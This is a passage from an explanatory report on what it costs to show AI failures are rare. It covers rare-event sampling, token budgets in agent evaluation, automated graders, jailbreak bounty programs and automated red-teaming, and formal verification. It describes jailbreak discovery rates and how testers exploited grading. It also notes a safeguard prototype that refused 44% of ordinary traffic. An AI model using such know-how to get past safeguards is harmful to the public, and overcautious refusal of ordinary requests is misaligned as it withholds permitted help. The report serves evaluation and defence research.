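Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and change how samples are allocated. Their program generates thousands of answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones, first by the model's internal activations and later by how harmful the text looks. It copies answers in sparsely filled groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the answers' weights to preserve the total probability. In a test on a tiny story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version of the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling to measure that rate. Grouping by toxicity score alone needed 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling,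 and random grouping needed 5.6 times as many.

The samples remain usable if the definition of a failure widens, as it might if a hospital lowered its dose limits. In one test, the researchers loosened the toxicity threshold until the true rate was 2.9 in 10,000. Their old samples gave estimates of 2.9 to 3.3 in 10,000. Samples from the steering method of Angell and colleagues, which had targeted the narrower definition, gave an estimate of only 1.2 in 10,000.

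Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, report the largest reduction in compute. They retrain the copy to produce the failure while penalizing it for drifting too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, plain sampling would have needed on average over 800 times as much compute as their method, retraining included. Plain sampling takes about 100 billion answers to estimate a one-in-a-billion rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate. On the smaller of their two models, 128 samples after retraining typically gave an estimate within a factor of 16 of the true rate in 95% of repetitions.

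However, most of these events were very simple, such as whether a particular token (a word or part of a word) appears in a text of at most 50 tokens. The researchers chose simple events so that they could calculate the true probabilities and check the estimates against them. The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The retraining requires a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. For a single token, the token's probability can serve as the score, but for failures such as a dangerous dose or a deleted database, someone has to devise one.

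*Splitting* is another way to use such a score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. If nine steps each have a one-in-ten chance, given the step before, the failure has a probability of one in a billion. Ideally, each further tenfold reduction in p adds one step instead of multiplying the work by ten, so the compute cost would rise much more slowly than with plain sampling. In practice, the search can fail to reach the rare failure. When Yang and colleagues tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which also uses a score to guide its sampling, it recorded no failures for events rarer than about one in 100,000.

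All of these methods can underestimate p without any sign of trouble. If the altered copy has learned one way to fail and the original sometimes fails in another, the samples may never include the second way and still agree well with each other. Yang and colleagues say that their checks cannot certify coverage of failures they have not observed. The certificate for drones in the previous section guards against this, but its sample size still grows in proportion to 1/p. The experiments on language models have therefore greatly reduced the compute needed to estimate how often rare failures occur, but not the compute needed to guarantee a bound. The methods that steer, retrain or read a model's activations also require access to its internals, which paid API access usually does not include.

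### How the token budget changes an agent's score

Agents are AI systems that work through a task over many steps, often with software tools. Their evaluators have to decide how many tests to run and how long each may last, usually by capping the number of tokens. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this cap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 398 tasks from five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. In half the attempts, the model received feedback on whether its submitted answers were right.

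| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
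| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra tokens help most where a model can use them to check its work or try another approach. The FrontierMath average covers only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. A flat curve can be misleading. On HealthBench, longer attempts barely raised scores, but splitting the same budget among ten separate attempts raised the chance of at least one good answer from 50% to 78%.

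The effect is largest in computer security, where a high score means that a model could help an attacker. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks in a suite of short hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite AISI describes would take a person 12 hours.

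A small token budget is riskier than a small number of tests because it can produce a strong claim that is wrong. If the dosing assistant passes only 300 tests, the bound on its failure rate is 1%, which is clearly a weak claim. Hacking tests show the risk of a small token budget. AISI's simulated network attack *The Last Ones* would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an evaluator ran it 3,000 times with a cap of 10 million tokens and every attempt failed, the rule of three would put the chance of success below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. That bound would apply only to attackers who stop at 10 million tokens.

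In earlier work, AISI found that success rates rise by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. The tokens needed also grow with the length of the task, from thousands for a task that takes a person a minute to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot carry out an attack that would take a person a week may therefore need a token budget hundreds of times larger than for an attack that would take an hour.

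McFadyen and colleagues give their budgets in tokens. If every attempt on the five benchmarks had used its full allowance, each model would have consumed about 55 billion tokens, which would cost $55,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The real total was lower because attempts ended when the model solved a task with feedback or kept repeating an answer.

Even ten attempts per task are too few to measure rare successes well. A model that can complete an attack once in a hundred attempts has a 90% chance of failing all ten. Bounding the chance of success at one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts. At 10 million tokens each, they would cost $30,000 at the same price, and a bound of one in a million would cost $30 million. Each attempt would cost as much as the pharmacist in the previous section charged to grade one answer. Some of this compute is wasted on tasks whose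 results are already clear. AISI has released a tool called optstop that stops testing each task once its estimate is precise enough.

### What automated graders miss

Millions of answers are affordable only if a program grades them. Suppose the program misses a share m of the failures. An evaluator who sees no failures can then rule out only a rate of detected failures, p · (1 − m), and the number of tests rises to

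n ≈ ln(1/α) / (p · (1 − m))

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million with 95% confidence takes 3.0 million tests if the grader catches every failure. That rises to 3.3 million if the grader misses 10% of failures, 6.0 million if it misses half, and 30 million if it misses 90%.

The correction works only if the evaluator knows m, the share of failures the grader misses. The evaluator can estimate m by planting known failures among the answers. If the grader catches all 29 of 29 planted failures, m is below 10% with 95% confidence. Showing that m is below 1% takes 299 planted failures, all of them caught. This test's chance of error adds to the main test's, so two results at 95% confidence support a combined claim at only 90%. The planted failures also have to resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange when nobody has seen a real one. In July 2025 AISI published a statistical framework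 for assessing automated graders in the same analysis as the main results.

False alarms add the expense of human review. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers, three million answers produce about 3,000 false alarms, and people have to read them all to find out whether any is a real failure. At five minutes and the pharmacist's ten dollars each, the reading takes 250 hours and costs $30,000, as much as generating and grading all three million answers at one cent each. For a bound of one in a billion, the review and the compute each cost $30 million, and the reading takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Labor grows in proportion to 1/p, just as compute does, unless the false-alarm rate falls.

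A stricter standard for flagging reduces false alarms but usually misses more failures. The keyword check that Jones and colleagues used for open-ended answers can make both kinds of error. It counted an answer about chlorine gas as harmful if the word "bleach" appeared, so it would flag a warning never to mix bleach with vinegar and miss instructions that used a brand name instead. Most hacking and programming tasks avoid the problem because a program can check whether the agent found a hidden code or made the software work, but few harmful answers can be checked this way.

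### How far falling prices help

In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman, of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and only 0.04 cents within 18 months (Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). The rate of decline ranges from 7-fold a year for games to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary more widely, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

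If compute were the only cost, a 13-fold fall in price each year would let a fixed budget support a failure bound about ten times lower every year, for a system of fixed capability. Lowering the bound from one in a thousand to one in a million would take a little under three years. But the trend describes whichever model is the cheapest to reach a given score at the time, and an evaluator of the dosing assistant has to run that particular assistant. If its developer replaces it with a cheaper, equally capable model, most of the old evidence no longer applies. The grader is easier to replace, although a new one needs its own test for missed failures.

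Labor does not get cheaper at the same rate. In the example above, the three million answers cost $30,000, and reading the 3,000 false alarms cost another $30,000. After a 13-fold fall in price, the answers would cost about $2,300, but the reading would still cost $30,000. The total would drop from $60,000 to about $32,300, so the same budget would buy fewer than twice as many tests.

Evaluators of new frontier systems benefit even less from falling prices. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, so anyone who needs the evidence before release pays close to the highest price. Newer models also make better use of long attempts, so a fair test requires a larger budget. AISI cites a recent model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch. At a dollar per million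 tokens, a billion-token attempt costs $1,000, and 3,000 of them cost $3 million.

### Laboratory questions and real use

The experiments on rare failures have mostly reduced the compute needed to measure F(x), the chance that the model fails on a given question. They provide little information about P(x), the question's share of real use, because researchers chose the questions or had a model write them. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Their tests of power-seeking used multiple-choice questions, and they caution that a model may act differently when its answers are open-ended.

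Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the dosing assistant fails once in 10,000 times on the usual wording of a question and once in 100 on another wording that 1% of users choose. The unusual wording accounts for about half of all failures, so evaluators who left it out would estimate the failure rate at about half its true value, however many answers they sampled.

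## Red-teaming studies and the hours needed to find a weakness

A red team looking for the dosing assistant's worst failures would try whatever seemed most likely to work, not questions drawn at random. It would learn from each refusal and stop when it succeeded or ran out of time. Sampling theory doesn't give the number of attempts such a search needs, because the attempts are neither independent nor representative of real use. Ten thousand variations on one idea may be less useful than a single new idea. A red team that fails can report only that people of a certain skill found no weakness after a certain amount of effort.

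In most studies that measured this effort, testers looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject, such as biological weapons. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

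### Anthropic's bounty programs

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured the effort that outsiders put into attacking a new safeguard at Anthropic. The safeguard consists of two additional models, called classifiers, that read users' messages and the main model's answers and block harmful ones. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. They spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. (The central estimate, based on usage logs and participants' own reports, was 4,720 hours, which the researchers say may be too high.)

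None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine contained answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $32 for each of 3,000 hours. That is a low rate for skilled labor, because participants in a prize contest earn almost nothing if they find nothing.

The system the testers attacked was too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's public chatbot. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but Sharma and colleagues tested it on collections of attacks, without a new round of human testers. The 3,000 hours therefore support a claim only about the strict prototype. One report appeared to show a complete success, but the researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had connected the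 classifiers to the model. They did not count it against the classifiers, although an attacker could have exploited the mistake too.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further bounty programs on four systems, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

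| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Compute cost of the safeguard, relative to the 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 design, in a newer version | 695,000 | 13 | 4, found after 27 hours on average | 100% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, found after 100 hours | 150% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one screening for the other | 569,000 | 5 | None | 27.8% |
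| The production version | 198,000 | 1, found after 30 hours | None | 3.5% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which refuses 0.05% of real traffic. If the 2025 design still adds about 24% to the cost of running a model, the production version adds less than 1%. A company that spends $100 million a year on running its models would then save more than $20 million a year by using the production version instead of the 2025 design, far more than the bounties cost. The safeguard adds to the cost of every answer, while the company pays for red-teaming once for each version it tests.

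The production version had the lowest discovery rate, with one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. However, if the two systems were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favorable to the production version about 15% of the time. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

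### What a fruitless search supports

Suppose that a group of testers finds universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

As in the rule of three, requiring this chance to be at most 5% gives an upper bound on the discovery rate, at 95% confidence, of

λ ≤ 3/T

The 3,000 hours of red-teaming in Anthropic's first program put an upper bound on λ of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. λ is a rate per hour of skilled searching, whereas p is per use.

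The bound is weaker than it might seem from the large number of hours. At one find per 1,000 hours, a similar group would have about a 10% chance of finding a weakness in its next 100 hours and a 95% chance in its next 3,000. Even when a search finds nothing, a group that repeats it could therefore be almost certain to succeed.

A developer will usually care about a particular kind of attacker, one with E hours to spend, and want the attacker's chance of success to be at most q. For small q, the attacker's chance is about λE, so the developer needs

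T ≈ 3E/q

Testers must search for 6,000 hours without finding a weakness to show that an equally skilled attacker with 100 hours has at most a 5% chance of finding one. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that costs $600,000. Showing that the chance is at most 1% takes 30,000 hours and $3 million. For a thousand such attackers, showing that there is at most a 5% chance that any of them succeeds takes six million hours and $600 million. The cost rises in proportion to the attackers' total hours, and at the 5% level testers must search for 60 hours for each hour the attackers spend.

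### Why the discovery rate changes

The calculation treats every hour of searching as equal, so 3,000 hours split among 183 people counts the same as 3,000 hours by one person. But people learn a system as they attack it. That split comes to about 16 hours each, or 26 on the central estimate. In the later program, the four universal jailbreaks against the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours to find, so many participants in the first program may have stopped before their search became productive.

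Testers also vary in skill. They spent a combined 1,736 hours to produce one high-risk jailbreak in the production version, but the person who found it needed only 30. The larger number therefore offers little reassurance to a developer worried about someone of that ability.

If the rate changes over time, the chance of finding nothing becomes

exp(−∫ λ(t) dt)

and a fruitless search bounds only the average rate for those people during those hours. Suppose that new tools later make each hour of searching k times as productive. The old search then supports a bound of only 3k/T. If k is ten, Anthropic's 3,000 hours rule out no more than one find per 100 hours, although nothing about the safeguard has changed.

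Shared methods can make red-teamers much more than ten times as productive. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares expert attacks on two systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the first system in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the second because they had to develop a new one. Each system was searched only once, so some of the 40-fold difference could be luck. But if both had the same constant discovery rate, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time.

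Part of the improvement could be lost if someone published the seven-hour jailbreak. Until the developer fixed the weakness, other attackers would need only minutes to exploit it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

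Progress is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same AISI work, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and both sources attribute the gains to deliberate investment by developers. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable successor will be at least as hard to break. Davies calls time to break "a pretty rough metric" and says AISI's attackers became more sophisticated whenever defenders made progress.

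### Replacing testers with compute

Automated red-teaming uses programs, often language models, to generate and try attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts on four leading models. The researchers calculated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took less than $300. The program found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

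At those prices, a program can test a weakly defended model for less than a human expert earns in a day. Testing strong safeguards costs far more. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 hours, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6, and it also used expert human testers. At an illustrative $1 per GPU-hour, the compute would cost $700,000, about seven times what Anthropic paid out in its first bounty program.

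Compute replaces some kinds of labor better than others. FAR.AI's program combines known techniques, and its headline prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, the number of universal jailbreaks rose about tenfold when an expert could learn from the results and refine the attacks. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system also relied on automated tools. In both cases, automation made skilled people more productive but did not make them unnecessary. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers still need regular human red-teaming, because a safeguard tuned only against automated tests can overfit to them.

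Automation saves the most on repeated tests, because a program can rerun every old attack on a new version for the cost of the compute, while a human team has to be hired again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) gives counts from the AI security group 0DIN for three successive Anthropic models: 130 jailbreaks worked against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5. Such counts show that old weaknesses are disappearing, but a developer can get this result by fixing each known jailbreak without making new ones harder to find.

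Attackers can use the same tools. If the price of a search fell 13-fold in a year, as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has, the $14,000 search would cost about $1,100 a year later. The fall might be smaller, since the developer sets the price of queries to its own model. Still, a dollar figure should be dated, and the evidence behind it should be renewed even if the model stays the same.

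Automation also creates work for the people who check its results. In July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub split its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Reports of broken AI safeguards are harder to check than reports of most software flaws, because people disagree about what counts as a break. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. 0DIN's 11 working jailbreaks and FAR.AI's failure to find a universal one concern the same model, and both results can be correct if the 11 were too narrow to meet FAR.AI's definition. *Towards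 a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, says that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

### The supply of skilled testers

Safeguards that resist amateurs have to be tested by more skilled people, who are scarcer. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run public jailbreaking contests since September 2024. In the first, contestants broke some models within minutes, and clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer. In October 2026 the company opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Fortune that setting up these attacks takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot,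 and that the pool of people able and willing to do it has shrunk. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the community still has about 15,000 members, but that keeping them engaged has taken a lot of work. Supplying the six million hours in the earlier example would take 400 hours from each member.

Larger prizes may attract some people from neighboring fields, but the prizes would have to compete with pay for ordinary security work. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical security finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), almost five times Anthropic's highest prize for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic more than doubled its top prize between 2025 and its later programs, yet the production version drew about 1,700 hours of testing, compared with at least 3,000 for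 the prototype. This comparison is loose because the programs may have differed in length and in how many people they invited.

Training can relieve part of the shortage. Fredrikson thinks that an undergraduate, even from a nontechnical field, could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the relaunched platform includes exercises for beginners. Biology is harder, because judging whether an answer about a pathogen would work in a laboratory usually requires someone who has spent years in one. Anthropic's programs avoided this problem by having a language model compare each answer with those of an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues found that this grading did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from usable instructions, and that their testers mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the safeguard. AISI cautions that its own measure records whether a model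 complied, not whether the information was accurate. The evidence of a shortage is weaker for biologists than for security testers, but a developer that needed fifty more biologists with security skills by next month could hardly train them in time, whatever it paid.

### Effort as a measure of safety

Software engineers have long said that testing can reveal faults but can never prove there are none, and this is especially true of red-teaming. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025, so a safety case that claimed a new system had none would probably be wrong, however long its developer had searched. Similarly, Anthropic's first program found no universal jailbreak, but a later one found four in a less strict system of the same design.

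A developer can make a more modest claim, that breaking the system takes more resources than most attackers have. Safe manufacturers already make this kind of claim. A common American rating means only that experts with tools failed to open the door in 30 minutes of working time. FAR.AI's prices serve a similar purpose. A model that costs $58 to break offers little protection against anyone, while one that costs over $14,000 would stop many people acting alone, though probably not a government or a well-funded group.

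The measured effort could be too low or too high for a real attacker. Anthropic told its testers how the safeguard worked and which of their answers had passed, which a real attacker wouldn't know. AISI also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But testers could collect payment once they got half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for anything worse.

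AI systems also differ from safes in that a published jailbreak works for everybody until the developer fixes it, while a burglar who opens one safe still has to open the next. The relevant measure is therefore the total effort everyone puts into searching until someone succeeds and shares the method. Attackers can also choose among models. If two systems offer similar help with a weapon and one costs $58 to break, spending more to prove that the other costs $14,000 to break does little to stop them.

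## Records of what formal verification has cost and what it covers

Unlike random tests and red-teaming, a formal proof covers every case within its specification and assumptions, so it supports a claimed failure rate of one in a billion as readily as one in a thousand. Its cost depends on the system's size, the property being proved and the available tools, but not on the failure rate claimed.

However carefully a computer checks a proof, the specification or an assumption may still be wrong. Under the worst-case formula of Bloomfield and colleagues, if an assessor has a 1% doubt about them, the failure probability could be as high as 1%.

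### The seL4 kernel

The most detailed cost record is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. One bug in a microkernel can undermine every program on the machine. In July 2009 an Australian team finished proving that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code behave as a written specification requires. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported what the work required in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

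Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took 20.5, of which nine went into general tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Most of the rest went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must stay true after every operation. Together, the kernel and proof cost about $3.1 million, or $362 per line of code.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares this with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. An industry rule of thumb puts certification at the scheme's second-highest level at $1,000 per line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $8.7 million and give less assurance. Klein and colleagues expect that a second kernel would take eight person-years, or $127 per line. These comparisons come from people who build verified software, and the certification figure is an estimate,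 not a recorded cost. Proof is expensive compared with leaving software uncertified. According to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the same team, a similar kernel with no proof cost a half to a third as much as seL4, excluding seL4's one-off tools.

The $3.1 million that seL4 cost would buy 310 million automatically graded tests at one cent each. If none failed, they would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 100 million. At ten dollars a test, the same money would buy 310,000 tests and support a bound of about one in 100,000. For stricter claims than these, a proof at seL4's price would be cheaper than testing, provided the system can be formally verified.

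Student projects and an early port to other hardware had revealed 16 defects in the kernel's C code, and verification revealed another 144. Many of these were typing errors or misreadings of the design, but some could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

Later proofs took less work because they built on the first. Showing that a program cannot alter data without permission took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of the team's estimate for proving it directly on the code. Proving that the compiled program matches the C code took another two person-years, and users then no longer had to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code. Further proofs can remove some doubts one at a time, each requiring more work, but they can't establish that a particular chip works as its manual describes.

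### The price of changing a verified system

By 2014 the seL4 proofs and specifications ran to 480,000 lines, and the team had kept them up to date through years of changes.

| Change to seL4 | Work to build it | Work to re-prove the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimization | About a day | 2 to 3 days |
| A system call that combines existing ones | A day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
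| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A new single-use permission for replies, under 5% of the code | Not reported | About 1 person-year |

The amount of new code poorly predicts the effort needed to repair the proof. The reply permission was a small change, but it broke invariants on which much of the kernel relied, and repairing the proof took 17% of the original effort. The team does not re-prove every improvement immediately, so the verified version lags slightly behind the unverified one. Its fast path for passing messages took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version.

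Even so, a proof survives change better than a test record does. After each edit, a computer rechecks the whole proof and identifies the parts that no longer hold. An evaluator has no equivalent list of outdated test results after a model is retrained, because retraining can alter every answer. Klein and colleagues also point out that fixing implementation bugs, a common reason for changing code, is no longer needed once the code is verified.

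### Exact proofs about neural networks

Engineers can write a specification for a kernel because they designed it to do something specific. A trained network has no comparable design, but engineers can still state a rule for its outputs and check whether any input in a given region produces an output that breaks it. Exact verification either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

Neural networks are hard to verify because they are nonlinear. Many use neurons called ReLUs, which compute max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. For any fixed choice of which neurons are at zero, the network is a linear function that a computer can check quickly. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of neurons at zero. Modern verifiers avoid checking most of them by computing bounds on the output over the whole region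 of inputs. If the bounds rule out a violation, the verifier stops. Otherwise it splits the problem, either by dividing the region or by fixing whether a neuron is at zero, and computes new bounds for each part.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "a or b or c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute a clause:

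1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

For each clause, the network computes a value that equals 1 if at least one of the clause's three terms is true and 0 if none is. For "not a", it uses 1 − a. These values add up to the number of clauses only if every clause is true, and further neurons reject inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input reaches that total could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. The result concerns the worst case, and many practical questions are much easier.

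In 2017 the same researchers verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The current state of the field is visible in an annual contest for verification programs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, including these:

| Problem set | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
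|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Every point in a small box around an encoded sentence gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule over ranges of five inputs |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 leaves the image's label the same |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | A generated image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
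| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | Small changes to between one and 150,528 pixel values leave the label the same |

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. Each problem set had a total time limit of six hours, though one group of entrants notes that a single problem can take several days. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes an addition to the winning program that discards parts of the search early. The addition cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems, but it does not remove exponential growth.

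A large parameter count can make these results look stronger than they are. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but the property checked concerns tiny changes to one image at a time. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two in the ViT set have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small for a language model, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as either.

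The safeNLP set comes closest to the dosing assistant. One of its two networks filters medical questions. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box, or range of values for those numbers, that contains the sentence and several machine-made rewordings. The proof covers infinitely many points in the box, but a patient's own wording may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the model that encodes the sentences.

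Verifiers contain mistakes too. In the main track, three of the seven programs together gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Some counterexamples broke the rule on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave up exactness in 2019 to reach larger networks. Their method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Let q be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If q is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

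R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The formula holds for any network, because it uses only the network's answers.

Evaluators have to estimate q from n noisy copies. If all of them get the same label, the lowest value of q consistent with that result at confidence 1 − α satisfies qⁿ = α, so

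R = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The sampling step is the zero-failure calculation behind the rule of three, applied to noisy copies of one image. At α = 0.001 it gives these radii:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83σ |

Increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to a million takes ten times the compute and enlarges the radius by 14%. Doubling the radius obtained with 100,000 copies would take about 500 trillion copies. More noise also enlarges the radius, but it makes the image harder to recognize. In the 2019 experiments, the method correctly labeled and certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, at a radius of 0.5.

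Each certificate covers one image, so a service that certified every answer with 100,000 copies would need about 100,000 times its normal compute. The method also depends on a measure of distance that tracks meaning. A photograph looks the same after a faint change to every pixel, but changing one word of an instruction can change the dose from two tablets to ten. In the 2025 competition, the program NNV similarly offered a sampling method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

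### What AI has done to the labor cost

Writing the proof was the largest expense for seL4. AI systems can now do much of that work, though in 2025 this was still mostly limited to short programs. In *vericoding*, a model writes code together with a proof that the code meets a given specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates from 27% in Lean, where the model has to spell out the proof, to 82% in Dafny, whose tools fill in many steps automatically. The tasks typically needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

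The same paper cites a rise in verification success from 68% to 96% in just over a year, on tasks where models only restore missing proof hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows that the 96% counts every task solved by at least one of several models, and that the best single model reached 89%. *AlgoVeri* (2026) used harder problems. It tested the same 77 classical algorithms in three languages, and success rates were 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) still described proof work on seL4 as largely human-driven.

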